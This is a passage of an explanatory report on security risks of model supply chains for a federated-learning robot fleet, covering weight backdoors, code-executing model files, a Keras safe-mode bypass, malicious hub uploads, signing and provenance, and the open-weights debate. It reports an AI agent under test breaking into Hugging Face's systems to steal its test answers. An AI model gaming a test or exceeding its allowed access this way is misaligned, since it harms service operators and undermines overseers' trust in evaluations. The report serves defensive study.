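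A base model's publisher could betray its users in the same way, and they would be less likely to notice. The sticker backdoor wouldn't slow the robots down, because an ordinary network performs the same multiplications whatever its weights are. There is also no source code to compare the weights with. Once a fleet has trained on them, going back to last month's version wouldn't help, because all the earlier versions came from the same base model. A company that wants to be able to stop using a compromised model quickly needs a tested spare built on a different base model, or a restricted mode in which the robots drive slowly and rely on their distance sensors.

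### A model file can carry code

The attacks in earlier sections are hidden in the weights, but some model files can also contain ordinary malicious software. Many Python programs save models with pickle, a format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file runs those instructions, which can include a command to steal passwords.

*A Study on the Security Risks of Model Sharing in Federated Learning* (Di Gennaro, Zanero and Carminati, 2026) applies this concern to fleets, where the server sends every client the model before training begins. It reviews known vulnerabilities and defences, and finds that old formats without built-in protection are still widely used and that public hubs make it easier to distribute malicious files on a large scale. One infected file could therefore run an attacker's code on all 1,000 robots. This would be far more useful to a thief than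 a privacy backdoor, because the code could upload the pictures directly.

Clients can also endanger the server. NVIDIA replaced pickle for messages between server and clients in NVFlare, its federated learning software, because of security concerns, according to NVIDIA's *Serialization*. An advisory reproduced by Corgea describes a flaw in versions before 2.1.2, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that could let an attacker on the network run code without an account. The flaw was in how the software handled credentials, not model files, but the cause was the same unsafe format, pickle.

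Model files can still be unsafe to load in some newer formats, although these describe the network in plain data, which should be safer. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run any code in two popular tools, Keras and Skops. A Keras file, for example, lists the network's layers by name. The team replaced a layer's name with that of a Python function that starts other programs, and Keras ran the function while loading the model. Keras's developers then allowed only functions from trusted modules, but the team used one of Keras's own functions to switch off the "safe mode" meant to protect the user.

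The developers fixed all six flaws, but many users haven't installed the fixes. Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode a reliable barrier, and that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

Users seem to trust such labels more than they should. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they were with short loading scripts. Average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the script switched on Keras's safe mode, and the number who worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8.

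The robot company can avoid most of this risk by writing the network's design into its own software and accepting files that contain only numbers. It would still need to trust the program that reads those files. A backdoor in the weights would still get through, because it too consists only of numbers.

### Malicious models on public hubs

Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier work that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months of monitoring. They also cite Protect AI, a company that scans the hub's files, which had flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. Many of these may be harmless. In a test by Digregorio's team, Protect AI flagged a model with a custom layer that did nothing.

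The scanners also missed two of the team's malicious Skops files, which the hub labeled "Safe" because none of its scanners could read that format. The team had Hugging Face's permission for the test and uploaded the files several weeks after the flaws became public. Such scanners look mainly for dangerous code, so their counts are of little use for estimating how many models on the hub have tampered weights.

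Some attackers trick users into running malware instead of exploiting a technical flaw. In May 2026, a repository on Hugging Face called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. It included a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. An earlier version of the report called that number "likely artificially inflated", so it's not a reliable measure of how many people the attack harmed.

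In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and says the company checked its published software packages and found them clean. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The agent entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets, where one file made the server reveal its passwords and another made it run code.

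According to that timeline, the agent was trying to steal the answers to its test, and the only customer content it accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with that test. The company says no hosted models were affected. But the agent reached the internal network and the system that stores the company's source code. An intruder with other aims might have tried to replace a popular base model, although it isn't clear from the published account that this would have worked. If it had, a fingerprint displayed on the same website would have been no protection, because the intruder could have replaced that too.

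### What signatures and records prove

The protections that software companies use against such substitutions also work for model files. One is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, which changes if even a single weight changes. If the robot company gets the correct hash from somewhere other than the hub, it can check that its download is the file the publisher meant to release.

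A digital signature makes this more convenient. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. An intruder who controls the hub but not the private key can't sign a replacement as the publisher. The company also has to make sure it has the publisher's public key, since an impostor can sign a file with their own key.

Software companies keep an inventory called a bill of materials, which for models would list the version in each product and what that version came from. With one, the robot company could take minutes to find every robot whose model derives from a bad base model. A provenance record also describes how the model file was produced, including the code, the data and the machine. If the training system signs this record and nobody has tampered with the system, the signed record can prove that a certain program ran on certain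 data.

A valid signature, a correct component list and an accurate training record don't prove that the weights are harmless, because a publisher who plants a backdoor by training on poisoned data can provide all three.

A fleet that learns every night needs more signatures than an ordinary product, because the company would have to sign each new common model. The robots should reject unsigned models and old ones that an attacker resends. The company could also record which earlier version and how many updates went into each new model. Under secure aggregation, however, it can't record what any single robot contributed. If one robot turns out to be malicious, the company may know which rounds it joined but can't subtract its influence.

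### Standards and official guidance

By 2026, common formats existed for most of these records. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a specification for signing models in 2025. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software inventories, can both describe models and their training data. Using them is mostly voluntary, and an inventory is only as accurate as the information the model's publisher provides.

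Government guidance also asks for testing. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, advises developers to verify where an acquired model came from and to test it for vulnerabilities before use. The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they share. It also advises them to treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. Developers following this advice would need to repeat the tests for each new base model. In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI announced EN 304 223, a standard based on the code.

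The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require software inventories for most connected products from December 2027. The Act defines software as computer code, so it's unclear whether the inventory must include a file of weights. A robot maker could conceivably list every compression library but omit the base model that controls whether its robots stop for obstacles.

These documents would help a company find a bad model and show that it had taken reasonable care, but they can't supply a reliable test for hidden backdoors, because nobody has one.

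### Do open weights help attackers or defenders more?

Publishing a base model's weights gives attackers a copy to study, but it also lets independent researchers look for flaws before attackers find them. The dispute over publishing weights became prominent in July 2026, when technology companies signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories when it appeared (Lichtenberg, 2026) and 235 by August 2 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

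The letter argues that open models let many teams find vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and make repairs. Closed models can also be breached or fail, and outsiders may not be able to tell. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They consider this a reason to manage the risk rather than prohibit open weights.

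Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied a few days later that he agreed with much of the letter and opposed a ban. But he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) also reports his argument that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release.

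Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories build on open models or sell the chips and services that run them, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their argument is mainly about powerful language models and people who misuse them, so only part of it applies to a robot's camera network.

Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion supports the argument for open weights. The company first gave its attack logs to commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The stolen credentials in the logs also never left the company. This is strong evidence that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves, but not that publishing a fleet's own base model makes the fleet safer.

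The benefit to attackers is easier to measure. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the public base weights made jailbreaks far more successful. A robot company can't avoid this by using a closed model over the internet, because federated learning requires the weights to be on the robots. It has to use either a public base model or a private one that stays secret only until someone breaks into a robot.

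If the base model is private, the robot company can still prune units, harden the network or test for triggers, because it has its own copy of the weights. It mainly loses the help of outsiders, who could have exposed Zhan and colleagues' largest backdoored model, for example, by rerunning a standard benchmark. A public release also makes it harder for a supplier to target one customer, since customers can compare hashes to check that they all received the same file. A supplier that sells weights privately could give the robot company a different version from its other customers.

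Public scrutiny helps only if users can act on the flaws it reveals. When researchers announce a flaw in a software library, attackers learn about it too, so users have to install the fix before attackers exploit it. With a base model, companies could remain exposed for months while they retrain and retest their copies. Open weights would therefore favour defenders more if companies could replace a base model quickly. The robot company could prepare by keeping some training pictures, with their owners' permission, and by practising the replacement on a few robots before it has to do it on all 1,000.
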